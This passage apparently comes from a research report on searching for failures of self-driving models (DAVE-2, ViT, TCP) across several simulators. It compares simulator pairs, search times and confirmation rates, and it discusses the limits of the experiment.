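The search found failures of all three models, so the basic method still works on the newer designs. TCP had fewer confirmed failures, partly because its searches lasted 3.5 hours instead of six. Searching in two simulators was slower for DAVE-2 than searching in one, but faster for TCP. This fits the earlier finding that guidance helps more when failures are rare, although only one of the nine comparisons for TCP was statistically significant.

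The best pair of simulators depended on the driving model. BeamNG and Donkey Car gave the most reliable failures for DAVE-2 and ViT, but for TCP the best pair was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% of failures confirmed. The team suggests that the first pair differs more in how the car moves and the second in how the scene looks, and that TCP is more sensitive to appearance. But with only three simulators, changing the pair also changes which simulator checks the results, so the 80% may reflect an easier check as much as a better search.

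The experiment compares search methods and does not measure a frontier radius for ViT or TCP, so it does not show whether that radius would rank newer models correctly. It also includes no model trained on its own driving, like those from comma.ai. Such a model might recover on some of the roads where these three fail.
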